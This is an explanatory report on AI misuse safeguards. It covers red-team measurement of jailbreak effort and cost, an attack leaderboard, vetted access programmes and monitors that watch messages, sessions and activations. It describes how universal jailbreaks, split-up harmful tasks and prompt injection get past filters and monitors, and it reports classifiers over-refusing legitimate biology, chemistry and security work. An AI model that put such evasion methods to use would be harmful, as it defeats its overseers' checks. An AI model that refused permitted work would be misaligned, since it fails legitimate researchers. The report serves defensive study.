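The reduction in cost is large and convincing, but the evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious jailbreak and none that answered all eight questions. If they had found serious jailbreaks at the same rate as for two classifiers in sequence, they would have found 1.7 on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. At the rate for the retested 2025 design, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, which they are not, and the models and target questions also varied between tests.

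The paper's claim about refusals may also overstate the improvement. It compares the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of requests when Anthropic retested it. The two intermediate systems refused fewer requests than the final one.

### Legitimate users who are refused

A service's average rate of wrongful refusals can be far lower than the rate for people whose work is close to a forbidden subject. Suppose 1% of a service's requests concern chemistry and all the wrongful refusals fall on them. An overall rate of 0.38% then means that 38% of chemistry requests are wrongly refused. Real wrongful refusals are probably less concentrated than this, but Anthropic found that its 2025 classifiers raised false positives more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

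The rate also depends on how strict the developer chooses to be. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure can't be compared directly with 0.05% of requests, because a session may contain many requests and Fable's filters also cover cybersecurity. Still, a company that can build a precise filter may choose to block more broadly because the model is more dangerous. At launch, Fable 5 blocked nearly all biology requests, including a "safety margin" of requests that were very probably harmless. Anthropic said the alternative was to delay general release by weeks or months.

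In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained it, which cut biology-related redirections by about 85%. The change mostly helped clinicians and people asking about symptoms, test results or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

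Security researchers have had a similar experience. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that new cybersecurity filters interrupt programmers about 60% less often per session, partly because the model is now allowed to look for vulnerabilities. But the filters still redirect other work that defenders do: writing exploits, scanning compiled programs for flaws, and penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to attack its own systems.

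Better classifiers should reduce excessive refusals, though researchers disagree about how easily. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* presents a test of whether models withhold dangerous biological knowledge and share the rest. It attributes excessive refusals to misjudgements of borderline requests, which developers could probably correct by defining more clearly what counts as dangerous. The results are also unstable, with refusals by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rising by almost 30% during the three-month study.

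LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 16 combinations of models and the software that lets them carry out research tasks. Many refused routine work, and the leading models also missed many hazards that the testers had hidden in realistic projects. LatchBio's explanation is that refusals follow the wording of a request more than the underlying biology. If so, clearer rules will help only when the classifier can also recognise what a data file contains.

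Some requests would remain hard to classify even with an excellent filter. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and an attacker could send a request identical to the vaccine maker's. To treat the two users differently, the developer needs to know something about who they are.

### Vetted access and its critics

Under vetted access, a developer checks people's identity and work, then gives them a version of the model with fewer restrictions. In July 2025 the Frontier Model Forum listed identity checks for biological capabilities as experimental or proposed. Just over a year later, Anthropic and OpenAI were both running such programmes.

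Anthropic has one access programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. Approved biologists can use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards meant for professional research, while its protections in other fields stay in place. The cybersecurity programme began with less capable models, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos-class models. OpenAI has two levels of access for biology. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers vetted organisations its mainline models and asks applicants about themselves and their plans. The second level offers GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model for more advanced work.

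This arrangement is better than a single filter for everyone because it lets the developer be strict with strangers without stopping all serious research. It also gives an attacker the extra work of obtaining a convincing institutional identity or taking over somebody else's. However, it lets a private company decide who counts as a legitimate scientist. Anthropic developed its life sciences programme and enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, so the government has some part in that decision too.

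Access checks are most likely to exclude people who have no recognised institution or whose institution is in an ineligible country. When Fable 5.1 launched, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, although Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit others in the US and abroad. By contrast, Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, reported that eligible organisations anywhere could apply to use OpenAI's specialised model from June 2026. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the academic plan is only for laboratories at US universities. A small laboratory elsewhere, perhaps one studying a disease common only in its own region, has to qualify as an organisation or use a more restricted model.

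Restrictions by nationality can also divide a workplace. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to some of its models. A critic quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* warned that blunt restrictions like this could split security teams and slow software repairs. Such restrictions could also push people towards workarounds that are harder to see.

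Vetting can also fail by admitting someone dangerous. An approved account is more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one, and an approved researcher may have a malicious colleague. The Frontier Model Forum suggests requiring users with extra access to follow good security practice, and watching their accounts for warning signs such as logins from unexpected places. For users who handle sensitive or classified information, however, the Forum accepts that access controls without detailed monitoring may be more appropriate.

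## How red teams measure the effort a safeguard demands

Almost every system fails if skilled people attack it for long enough. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that the Institute's testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. One system took them ten minutes and another took more than seven hours, a difference that a pass-or-fail result would not show.

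A pass can also mislead, because it means only that particular testers found nothing in the time they had. A developer could get almost any system to pass by hiring inexperienced testers or ending the test after an afternoon.

Red teams measure how much time or money an attacker has to spend to get past a safeguard. If using a model would save someone 50 hours of research but jailbreaking it takes 80, the model is no help to that person.

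### Effort curves

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could measure the effort needed to get around its safeguards. Each tester receives a set of harmful requests and tries to get the model to fulfil them. The developer records how many requests the model has fulfilled for that tester after each hour, which gives one curve per tester.

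The shape of the curve matters as well as its end point. Suppose a set contains 20 requests, and testers need 60 hours to fulfil them all against either of two systems. Against system A they fulfil none for 59 hours, then find a universal jailbreak that works on all 20 in the last hour. Against system B every request takes three hours. An attacker who needs only five answers could get them from B in 15 hours, but would need more than 59 hours for A. If somebody publishes the jailbreak for A, however, the next attacker can get all 20 answers from it within an hour, while new attackers must still spend three hours per answer on B.

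The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours tested, because a real attacker may persist for months. This step is the least reliable, since a curve that stays flat for 60 hours provides little evidence about the next 600. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testing to continue after release, when many more people start looking for weaknesses and may share what they find.

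### What makes a test credible

The requests have to represent what attackers would ask. Specialists in how an attack could unfold write them to cover the steps where a model might help. A set of only blatant requests would make the safeguards look stronger than they are, since filters recognise those most easily. Categories such as cybercrime are also hard to cover because they include so many routes to harm. For these, Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that are unusually easy to get a model's help with or unusually close to legitimate work. If testers cannot get help with even these tasks, they probably cannot get help with the rest.

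The developer also has to keep the test separate from training. A classifier that has learned the exact test questions will do well on them but may still miss the same questions in other words. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on new models, uses private questions for this reason. Training on the testers' attacks has to be limited too, because the safeguards would otherwise adapt to the habits of a few testers. In the design by Clymer and colleagues, the developer may train on those attacks only through the routine repairs it would also make after release.

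Each answer scores between 0, for no help, and 1, for as much help as the same model would give without safeguards. This comparison keeps the test focused on the safeguards. If the model answers a question badly even without them, an equally bad answer with them still scores 1. The scale also records partial successes, which matter because an attacker may be able to piece together several incomplete answers.

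Tests differ in how much they tell testers about the correct answer. A real attacker who acts on a wrong answer can lose a lot of time, so the most realistic test hides the reference answer and heavily penalises wrong submissions. Clymer and colleagues choose a test that is harder on the safeguards, in which testers see their score after each submission and can try again. Showing testers the reference answer from the start would be harder still, but this might be the only fair option in a long-running test, because returning testers would already know some of the answers.

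Testers should be at least as able and well equipped as the attackers the developer is worried about. Clymer and colleagues consider a novice acting alone with less than $30,000. To match or exceed such an attacker, they would hire contractors with a record of evading safeguards, tell them everything the public will know about the system, and let them use other AI models, a cash budget and jailbreaks sold on black markets. The testers could also start with the easiest requests, whereas someone building a weapon needs answers in a particular order. These advantages should make the measured effort lower than a novice's. This reasoning does not hold for a state agency or a wealthy criminal group, which may be more capable than the testers.

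Pay affects the result as much as skill does. Employees who own shares in the developer benefit when a model ships, which gives them a reason not to look too hard. Contractors on a flat wage may get bored. Clymer and colleagues would pay contractors a wage plus a bonus for each success, replace those who perform much worse than the rest, and pay participants in a public bounty only for requests they fulfil. The bonus also has to reward stealth, or testers will use crude attacks that would quickly get a real account banned. (The developer measures the delay from bans in a separate test and adds it to the testers' times.)

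### Hours to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute tested how much effort it took to get help with biological misuse from two leading AI systems released six months apart. An attack that was already public worked on the older system within ten minutes, while an expert needed more than seven hours to get past the newer system's safeguards and had to develop a new universal jailbreak. The Institute describes this as about a 40-fold increase in expert effort.

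The two times in that ratio aren't directly comparable, because the seven hours include inventing an attack, while the ten minutes leave out the time somebody else had spent inventing the public one. Part of the improvement may simply be that the newer system resisted attacks already in circulation. That resistance is still valuable, because many people who can copy an attack from the internet could not devise one, and the Institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did.

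The figures also come from one team and one successful attack on each system, so luck may have played a large part. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk about the Institute's red-teaming, Davies called time a "pretty rough metric".

Differences between domains were almost as large as the difference between the two systems. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Developers often build a filter for a single category, which leaves other categories much less protected. The Institute adds that a category with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend, because a strict filter inconveniences fewer people. Results also varied between companies, with some recent models taking about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours.

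More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. In data from a public attack competition, scores on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the improvement in safeguards mainly to companies' investment in classifiers and additional training, so a developer cannot expect its safeguards to improve just because its next model is more capable.

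The Institute has continued to find weaknesses in 2026. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the Institute's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks the model carried out over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the Institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

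Six hours is longer than the ten minutes Davies reported for requests outside biology. This may mean OpenAI had extended serious protection to cybersecurity, although Davies did not name the model or the categories involved.

The security vendor Penligent, summarising OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, reports that the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI reproduced and fixed the ones it was told about, but the Institute expected further testing to uncover similar methods. OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running 80 graphics processors for a year. That figure measures OpenAI's own effort rather than the effort an attacker would need to find a jailbreak.

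Any time to jailbreak also goes out of date as testers improve. Davies says that whenever defenders make progress, the Institute's team develops more sophisticated attacks. A system that took seven hours to jailbreak in 2025 might therefore take the same people much less time today, and one that takes six hours in 2026 may be better defended than one that took seven in 2025.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

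Comparing companies requires running the same attacks on every model. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in California, ran such a comparison in July 2026 and measured effort in dollars (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The team started with 67 known techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. They sampled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

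The attacks were attempts to get answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half the requests were highly technical, and the other half were less technical and openly stated a harmful aim. Outside experts checked that the highly technical requests made scientific sense and had little legitimate use. The experts agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where legitimate and harmful work overlap more.

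An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain. To save money, the team tested in three rounds. Within a domain, an attack had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests, then 12 of 24 new ones, and finally 54 of the full 72. This screening discards few good attacks, since one that works 75% of the time has a 97% chance of passing the first round.

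| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 (estimate) |

Expertise raised the share of attacks that were universal from 6% to 77% for Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two weaker models. The expert concentrated on a few effective techniques and left out those that usually fail. Random and expert attacks did best in the same domains, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently instead of finding new ones.

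Newer models were not always safer. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology against an earlier model, Grok 4.3, and none against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was at least as vulnerable as Grok 4.3.

When the team sent each of the 180 technical requests ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer to 15 of them at least once. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did so for one request, and Fable 5 did so for none.

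**What the dollar figures mean.** The averages of $58 and $278 are the team's spending on each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, and has to test it enough to trust it. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what a single attacker would spend:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × duplication factor

A candidate is one combination of techniques. Suppose each attempt costs 2 cents. The attacker tries every candidate on 8 requests and the most promising tenth on another 95, an average of 17.5 attempts per candidate. If one candidate in 50 is universal, the expected cost of finding one is $0.02 × 17.5 × 50 = $17.50. The duplication factor raises this cost if the successful candidates are mostly variants of one idea, because the attacker has to find that particular idea. A factor of 2 would raise the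 cost to $35.

Outside biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, this method puts the cost per domain at $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. These estimates depend heavily on the method. For cybersecurity in Grok 4.5, the simple average is $24, the estimate for a careful attacker is $206, and the estimate for one who skips the cheap first tests is $954. Grok was the cheapest of the four models to jailbreak under every setting the team tried, so the ranking is much more reliable than any single price.

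In the technical report for FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, $58 is the average cost of an attack on Grok 4.5 that is universal in at least one domain, and none of the attacks was universal in biology. The launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates this result by describing $58 as enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain tested.

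These figures cover the model company's charges for processing the attempts, so they are not market prices. They also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. An attacker without it would have to build the tools as well. Someone who finds a working jailbreak on a forum might pay almost nothing for it.

Three automated graders checked whether each answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the expected harmful content. All three had to agree before an answer counted as a success. To test the graders, FAR.AI compared their verdicts with human judgements of 600 answers. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of harmless answers as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes.

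These misses matter because of the 75% threshold. If the graders miss 23.6% of successes evenly, an attack that works on 90% of requests scores only about 69% and doesn't count. In biology they missed a third, so even an attack that always worked would score about 67%. The misses can't have been that even, since ten attacks did reach the threshold for biology against Grok 4.3. Still, the reported number of universal jailbreaks is probably too low, especially in biology. The developers' filters may also explain the lack of universal jailbreaks there, since Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked at least 80% of the plain biology requests before the model generated anything.

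Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models with no finds, blocked harmful requests in different ways. Fable 5's outer filters stopped every plain harmful request in all five domains. GPT-5.6 Sol's filters stopped most requests about biology and cybersecurity. They stopped few about chemistry or explosives, but the model itself almost always refused those.

FAR.AI did not measure how often either system refuses harmless requests. A system that refused everything would get a perfect score on this leaderboard, and Fable 5 was blocking almost all biology queries when FAR.AI tested it in mid-July. Anthropic relaxed that filter in August, so the July result may not apply to the current version. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that avoids this problem by scoring models both on refusing harmful requests, including under common kinds of attack, and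 on answering harmless ones.

FAR.AI published the Minimal Standard alongside the leaderboard. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques reliably produces harmful help in the five domains. FAR.AI argues that this is achievable because several developers already use the necessary defences and have described them publicly. Failing the standard is therefore good evidence that a developer has neglected available protections. Meeting it is much weaker evidence of safety. The standard is based on what other companies already do, not on how much damage a particular model could help cause, so an exceptionally dangerous model might need far more protection.

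FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as companies release new models, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all done since July. Gray Swan covers some of these models, but it measures the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. For chemical weapons, that chance is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts against Astra and 12 against Neon. One success is far less than a universal jailbreak, so these rates can't be converted into FAR.AI's dollar figures.

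### What zero finds can show

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it gives a minimum cost for finding one. The calculation starts from the fact that 1,000 random failures are unlikely if successes are common. Let *p* be the share of all possible combinations that would work as universal jailbreaks. The chance that 1,000 random picks all fail is

(1 − p)^1000

If *p* is 0.3%, this chance is about 5%, and it falls as *p* rises. So we can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 3 combinations in 1,000 work. Statisticians call this the rule of three. An attacker picking at random would need to test at least 333 combinations on average to find one that works. If each cost $40 to test properly, the total would be about $13,300. FAR.AI's own version of the calculation gives $14,200.

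The $14,200 figure is a lower limit on the average cost of an attack. Timm and colleagues describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend, which is too strong, because a lucky attacker could pay much less. If 3 combinations in 1,000 worked, someone who tested only 100 of them would have a 26% chance of finding one. The figure is also the same for both models in every domain, and for biology in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It doesn't show which of these defences is strongest, because the true cost could be slightly higher or unlimited.

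The lack of successful jailbreaks does not seem to be due to graders missing them. FAR.AI's reviewers read 100 randomly chosen answers from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no real successes after rechecking the disputed cases. FAR.AI also ran the first round against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning setting, which generally makes a model easier to jailbreak, so these two models did not get an easier test.

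### Attackers who adapt

The $14,200 figure applies only to attacks built from FAR.AI's 67 techniques. These are all fixed attacks, in which the attacker prepares everything in advance and, unlike real attackers, does not revise it after seeing the model's responses. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, but left them out because each one requires a costly new search against the live system. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated search method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

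FAR.AI's fixed attacks included no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in any domain, while the Institute's experts developed one for cybersecurity in six hours. Some of this difference could come from changes OpenAI made to the safeguards after the Institute reported its findings, since the two teams may have tested different versions. But the results are compatible even without those changes, because a system can resist every common attack and still fail against a few skilled people who have a working day to study it.

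The leaderboard is therefore most informative about the models that did badly. If random combinations of public techniques can defeat a safeguard for a few hundred dollars, an adaptive attacker can do at least as well. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the test rules out an easy attack but doesn't measure the cost of harder ones.

### What a harmful answer is worth

A successful jailbreak may not help anyone cause harm, because the answer could be wrong or the user might be unable to follow it. The UK AI Security Institute notes that its figures measure whether the model complied, not whether a novice could use the result. FAR.AI's graders checked that answers were specific and relevant but not that they were correct, so neither set of results measures uplift.

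Jailbreaks can make a model's answers less accurate, but it would be unwise to count on this as an extra safeguard because the effect appears to be weakening. Some attacks made Claude Opus 4 much less accurate in Anthropic's tests. However, the Institute found that its universal jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, and Timm and colleagues cite recent research in which the loss of accuracy disappears as models become more capable. Penligent reports that the cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 also appeared to preserve the model's performance on public tests of hacking skill.

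Red teams therefore need to measure what an attacker gains from a jailbreak as well as the effort it takes. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a common scale for this in November. The scale is modelled on the scores that security teams give to software vulnerabilities, and it grades a jailbreak by how much capability the attacker gains, how wide a range of requests it unlocks and how easy it is to use. A jailbreak that took ten minutes to find but yields only information available in a library could then rank below one that took experts a week but gives a novice working help with a weapon.

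## How misuse is detected across messages, sessions and accounts

Someone who spends hours looking for a jailbreak leaves a record of failed attempts on the developer's computers. A monitor can use that record to flag the user before an attempt succeeds, or soon afterwards. What it can detect depends largely on how much of the record it examines at once.

### Message, session and account history

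A message-level monitor, such as an input classifier that scores each request separately, judges one request or answer without the rest of the conversation. It is fast and the developer doesn't have to store anything, but it can only catch messages that are harmful by themselves.

Session scope covers a whole conversation or a whole run of an agent, which is a model that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for repeated near-copies of a request the model has already refused, since these suggest that someone is working on a jailbreak. A monitor needs access to the earlier request to recognise a near-copy. The paper also recommends looking for sudden moves from harmless questions to running code or opening sensitive data.

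Account history covers everything a user has done in separate sessions over days or weeks. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), an OpenAI executive gave the example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Many security staff have good reasons to ask either question, but the two together may point to a cyberattack.

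Checking a user's full history helps most when few ordinary users ask the same combination of questions. Suppose a harmful project needs answers to five questions, and 1% of a service's million users ask each one for ordinary reasons. Any single question puts the attacker among about 10,000 people. If ordinary users' questions are unrelated, practically nobody else asks all five, so the full history singles the attacker out. But if 200 users work in a field where all five questions come up, the attacker is one of 201, and a monitor that looks only at the questions can't tell the attacker from the others.

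Checking messages one at a time works particularly poorly for agents, because one click or command often reveals little about the overall task. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) reports that four monitors all caught a smaller share of harmful computer tasks than of ordinary harmful prompts. They usually caught even fewer of these tasks when they couldn't read the agent's written reasoning, which helps show the purpose of separate steps.

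### False alarms when misuse is rare

A monitor's recall is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on both figures and on how common misuse is.

Suppose 20 of 1,000,000 sessions are malicious, and a monitor has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Then

malicious sessions flagged = 20 × 0.9 = 18

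harmless sessions flagged = 999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

precision = 18 ÷ 1,018 ≈ 1.8%

Only about one flag in 57 is correct, even though the monitor wrongly flags just one harmless session in a thousand. Psychologists call it the "base-rate fallacy" when people judge a flag by the detector's accuracy and ignore how rare the event is. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict harmful actions, accounts for the rarity of harmful cases by reporting precision as if they made up 8% of the total, which is still 4,000 times the rate in the example.

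If a reviewer needs 15 minutes per flag, checking all 1,018 takes about 255 hours, or more than six people working full time for a week. Banning every flagged user automatically would avoid this work but punish about 1,000 innocent people to stop 18 attackers. It is better to use such an unreliable flag to trigger a second, more careful automated check. Suppose that check keeps 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones. Reviewers then get about 16 malicious sessions and 50 harmless ones, so about one flag in four is correct and the review takes less than 17 hours. However, the system now misses about four of the 20 malicious sessions instead of two.

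For reviewers, lowering the false-positive rate matters far more than raising recall. If the monitor in the example caught all 20 malicious sessions, about 2% of its flags would be correct. If it still caught 90% of them but raised a tenth as many false alarms, about 15% would be correct.

Real detectors can perform much worse than this. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors for agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector had an AUC of 0.879, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen run it should have let through. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. With its threshold set to catch about 80% of attacks, the detector produced 12.2 false alerts for every correct one when 2% of runs were attacks. When 0.1% were attacks, only one alert in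 250 was correct.

The false alarm rate also depends on what harmless users are doing. The same detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of harmless runs that closely resembled attacks, so a company that does security testing should expect a much higher rate than the service's average.

Developers also need a lot of data to show that a false-positive rate is low. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial service that screens text for harm in six categories. In three of them, 18–36% of flags would be correct if 1% of messages were harmful. The service made no false alarms in the other three, but each was tested on only 115 to 118 harmless English examples, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as 3.2%. At that rate, only one flag in five would be correct. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 3,000 harmless examples with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence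 that the rate is below 0.1%.

### The harm window

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measures both whether and when monitors flag misuse, because a flag raised after an agent has sent stolen data to an attacker is too late to stop the transfer.

A benchmark published in October 2026 contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In 582 of them, a user splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless on their own. Another 583 are harmless counterparts, and 582 are longer versions of the harmful tasks with unrelated requests mixed in. In 1,644, the agent refuses partway through. The remaining 2,828 cover prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email.

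The harm window opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful, and closes when it carries out the action that achieves the attacker's overall goal. In one 72-message transcript, a simulated theft of passwords, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. A monitor whose first flag comes at message 30 gets credit. A first flag at message 1 is too early because the agent has done nothing harmful, and one at message 71 is too late. Recall, which counts a flag anywhere in a harmful transcript, is then the sum of three shares:

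recall = flagged early + flagged inside the window + flagged late

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations, which differed in how much of the transcript they read and what they judged. Most were language models that scored suspicion from 1 to 10 at each step, and the first score to reach a threshold counted as the flag. The researchers considered only thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless transcripts. The table shows five of the monitors, all run on Google's open-weight model Gemma 4.

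| What the monitor read and judged | Recall, split-up tasks | First flag inside the window, split-up tasks | AUC, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message only | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| Whole conversation, judging the combined intent | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Passages that another model picked out | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
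| User requests and tool results only | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

The results support monitoring whole sessions. Two of these monitors judged the agent's latest action, and the one that could also read the earlier conversation caught 94% of split-up tasks, compared with 78% for the other. The results also show that a monitor built for one kind of attack can fail on another. The monitor that judged the combined intent of the conversation caught the largest share of split-up tasks but did little better than guessing on prompt injection.

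At this 10% budget, most monitors flagged 78% to 96% of all the split-up harmful tasks, but their first flag fell inside the window for only 14% to 50% of all the tasks. Almost all of the difference came from flags raised before the window. Only the first flag counts, so a monitor that flags a preparatory step gets no credit, even if it clearly detects the harmful act later. Of the 21 early flags the researchers examined, many were on preparations that did no direct harm, and one came before anything harmful had appeared in the conversation.

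Some of the early flags came just before the window, which opens with a message from the agent. Several monitors also score the user's messages, so they often flagged the request that the agent was about to accept. After correcting for this, Pramod and colleagues found that the monitor judging combined intent was about as well timed as the one judging actions. Allowing flags up to four messages early raised the in-window share by 0.14 to 0.27 for the five monitors they checked.

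The metric counts an early flag as a worse failure than it is. An early flag gives the developer the most time to respond, and blocking the agent at that point still prevents the harm, so it would count as a success under the timing condition from physical security. But whoever reviews the flag finds little evidence, because the user may so far have done only what a legitimate user would do. If the reviewer clears the user, the monitor must be able to raise a second alarm when the agent does commit to something harmful.

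The 10% budget would be far too high for human review at a large service, because it allows 100,000 false flags across a million harmless sessions. Pramod and colleagues note that research on controlling untrustworthy AI agents has used a budget of 2%, which would still allow 20,000. Their in-window figures are somewhat optimistic because they chose each threshold on the same transcripts they used for scoring. Choosing thresholds on separate transcripts lowered the in-window share for Gemma's monitors by about 0.12 on average.

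Refusals caused another kind of false alarm. When the agent refused at the point where it would otherwise have committed to harm, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28–48% of transcripts on most of the models tested. The monitor judging combined intent usually gave the refusal a suspicion score of at least 8 out of 10. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as mistakes because the agent did nothing harmful. That makes sense for a monitor used to decide whether to interrupt an agent, but for one used to review account history, a refused request is useful evidence about the user. A developer could therefore let the agent continue and still record the attempt.

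All the transcripts are partly artificial. Gemma 4 wrote the agents' messages and the split-up tasks' tool results, and language models labelled where the harm began in those tasks. When two models labelled the same 40 transcripts, they chose the same message in 67.5% of them, so the start of the window is sometimes uncertain by a few messages. The transcripts are also fixed, so the main results can't show how the monitors would perform against someone deliberately trying to evade them.

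### Activation probes

Rereading the whole conversation after each new message takes more and more compute as the conversation grows. For 70 messages of 200 tokens each, it means processing 497,000 tokens in total, about 35 times the 14,000 needed to read each message once.

A probe avoids most of this computation because it uses activations that the model has already produced. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the method to research that used probes to find out what information a model's internal states contain. Researchers later adapted probes into safety monitors, which often detect problems earlier than classifiers that read text.

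In November 2026 the company Reflection AI published a probe for detecting cyber misuse of its model Beam (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*). Unlike the simplest probes, it keeps a running numerical summary of the conversation. It updates this summary at every token and uses it to calculate a score between 0 and 1. The computation per token stays the same however long the conversation gets. If the score crosses a threshold, the system can intervene while Beam is still writing.

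The training data came from real use, outside suppliers and an automated red team. A language model divided each conversation into chunks of one request, action or explanation, and labelled them by answering a fixed set of policy questions. It left uncertain chunks unlabelled. The probe learned from about a million labelled chunks, which showed where in a conversation the harm occurred. When Alfano and colleagues instead trained probes with one label per conversation, the probes got better at recognising harmful conversations but worse at finding the harmful part. A probe's recall is therefore partly separate from its timing, as the harm-window results also suggest.

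The probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test data, with its threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a calibration set. Moonshot's language model Kimi K3, reading the text as a monitor, detected 72.7%. This comparison favours the probe because the same procedure produced its training labels and the test labels, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy. Leaving out the uncertain chunks probably made the test easier for both.

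Alfano and colleagues then tested the probe on attacks that had already defeated Beam's safeguards. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, had tried to produce 88 harmful behaviours and succeeded at least once on 77. When the researchers replayed the successful attacks with the probe running, 16 behaviours still had at least one success that the probe did not flag by the end of the response. The share of all attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%.

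The fall from 77 to 16 is a reduction of 79%, compared with 93% for individual attempts. The 79% figure is more relevant to a persistent attacker, who needs only one attack that works. Shade had no feedback from the probe when it made these attacks, so the test does not cover attackers who adapt to the probe. However, the probe made most of its detections before Beam began its answer, early enough to stop the answer.

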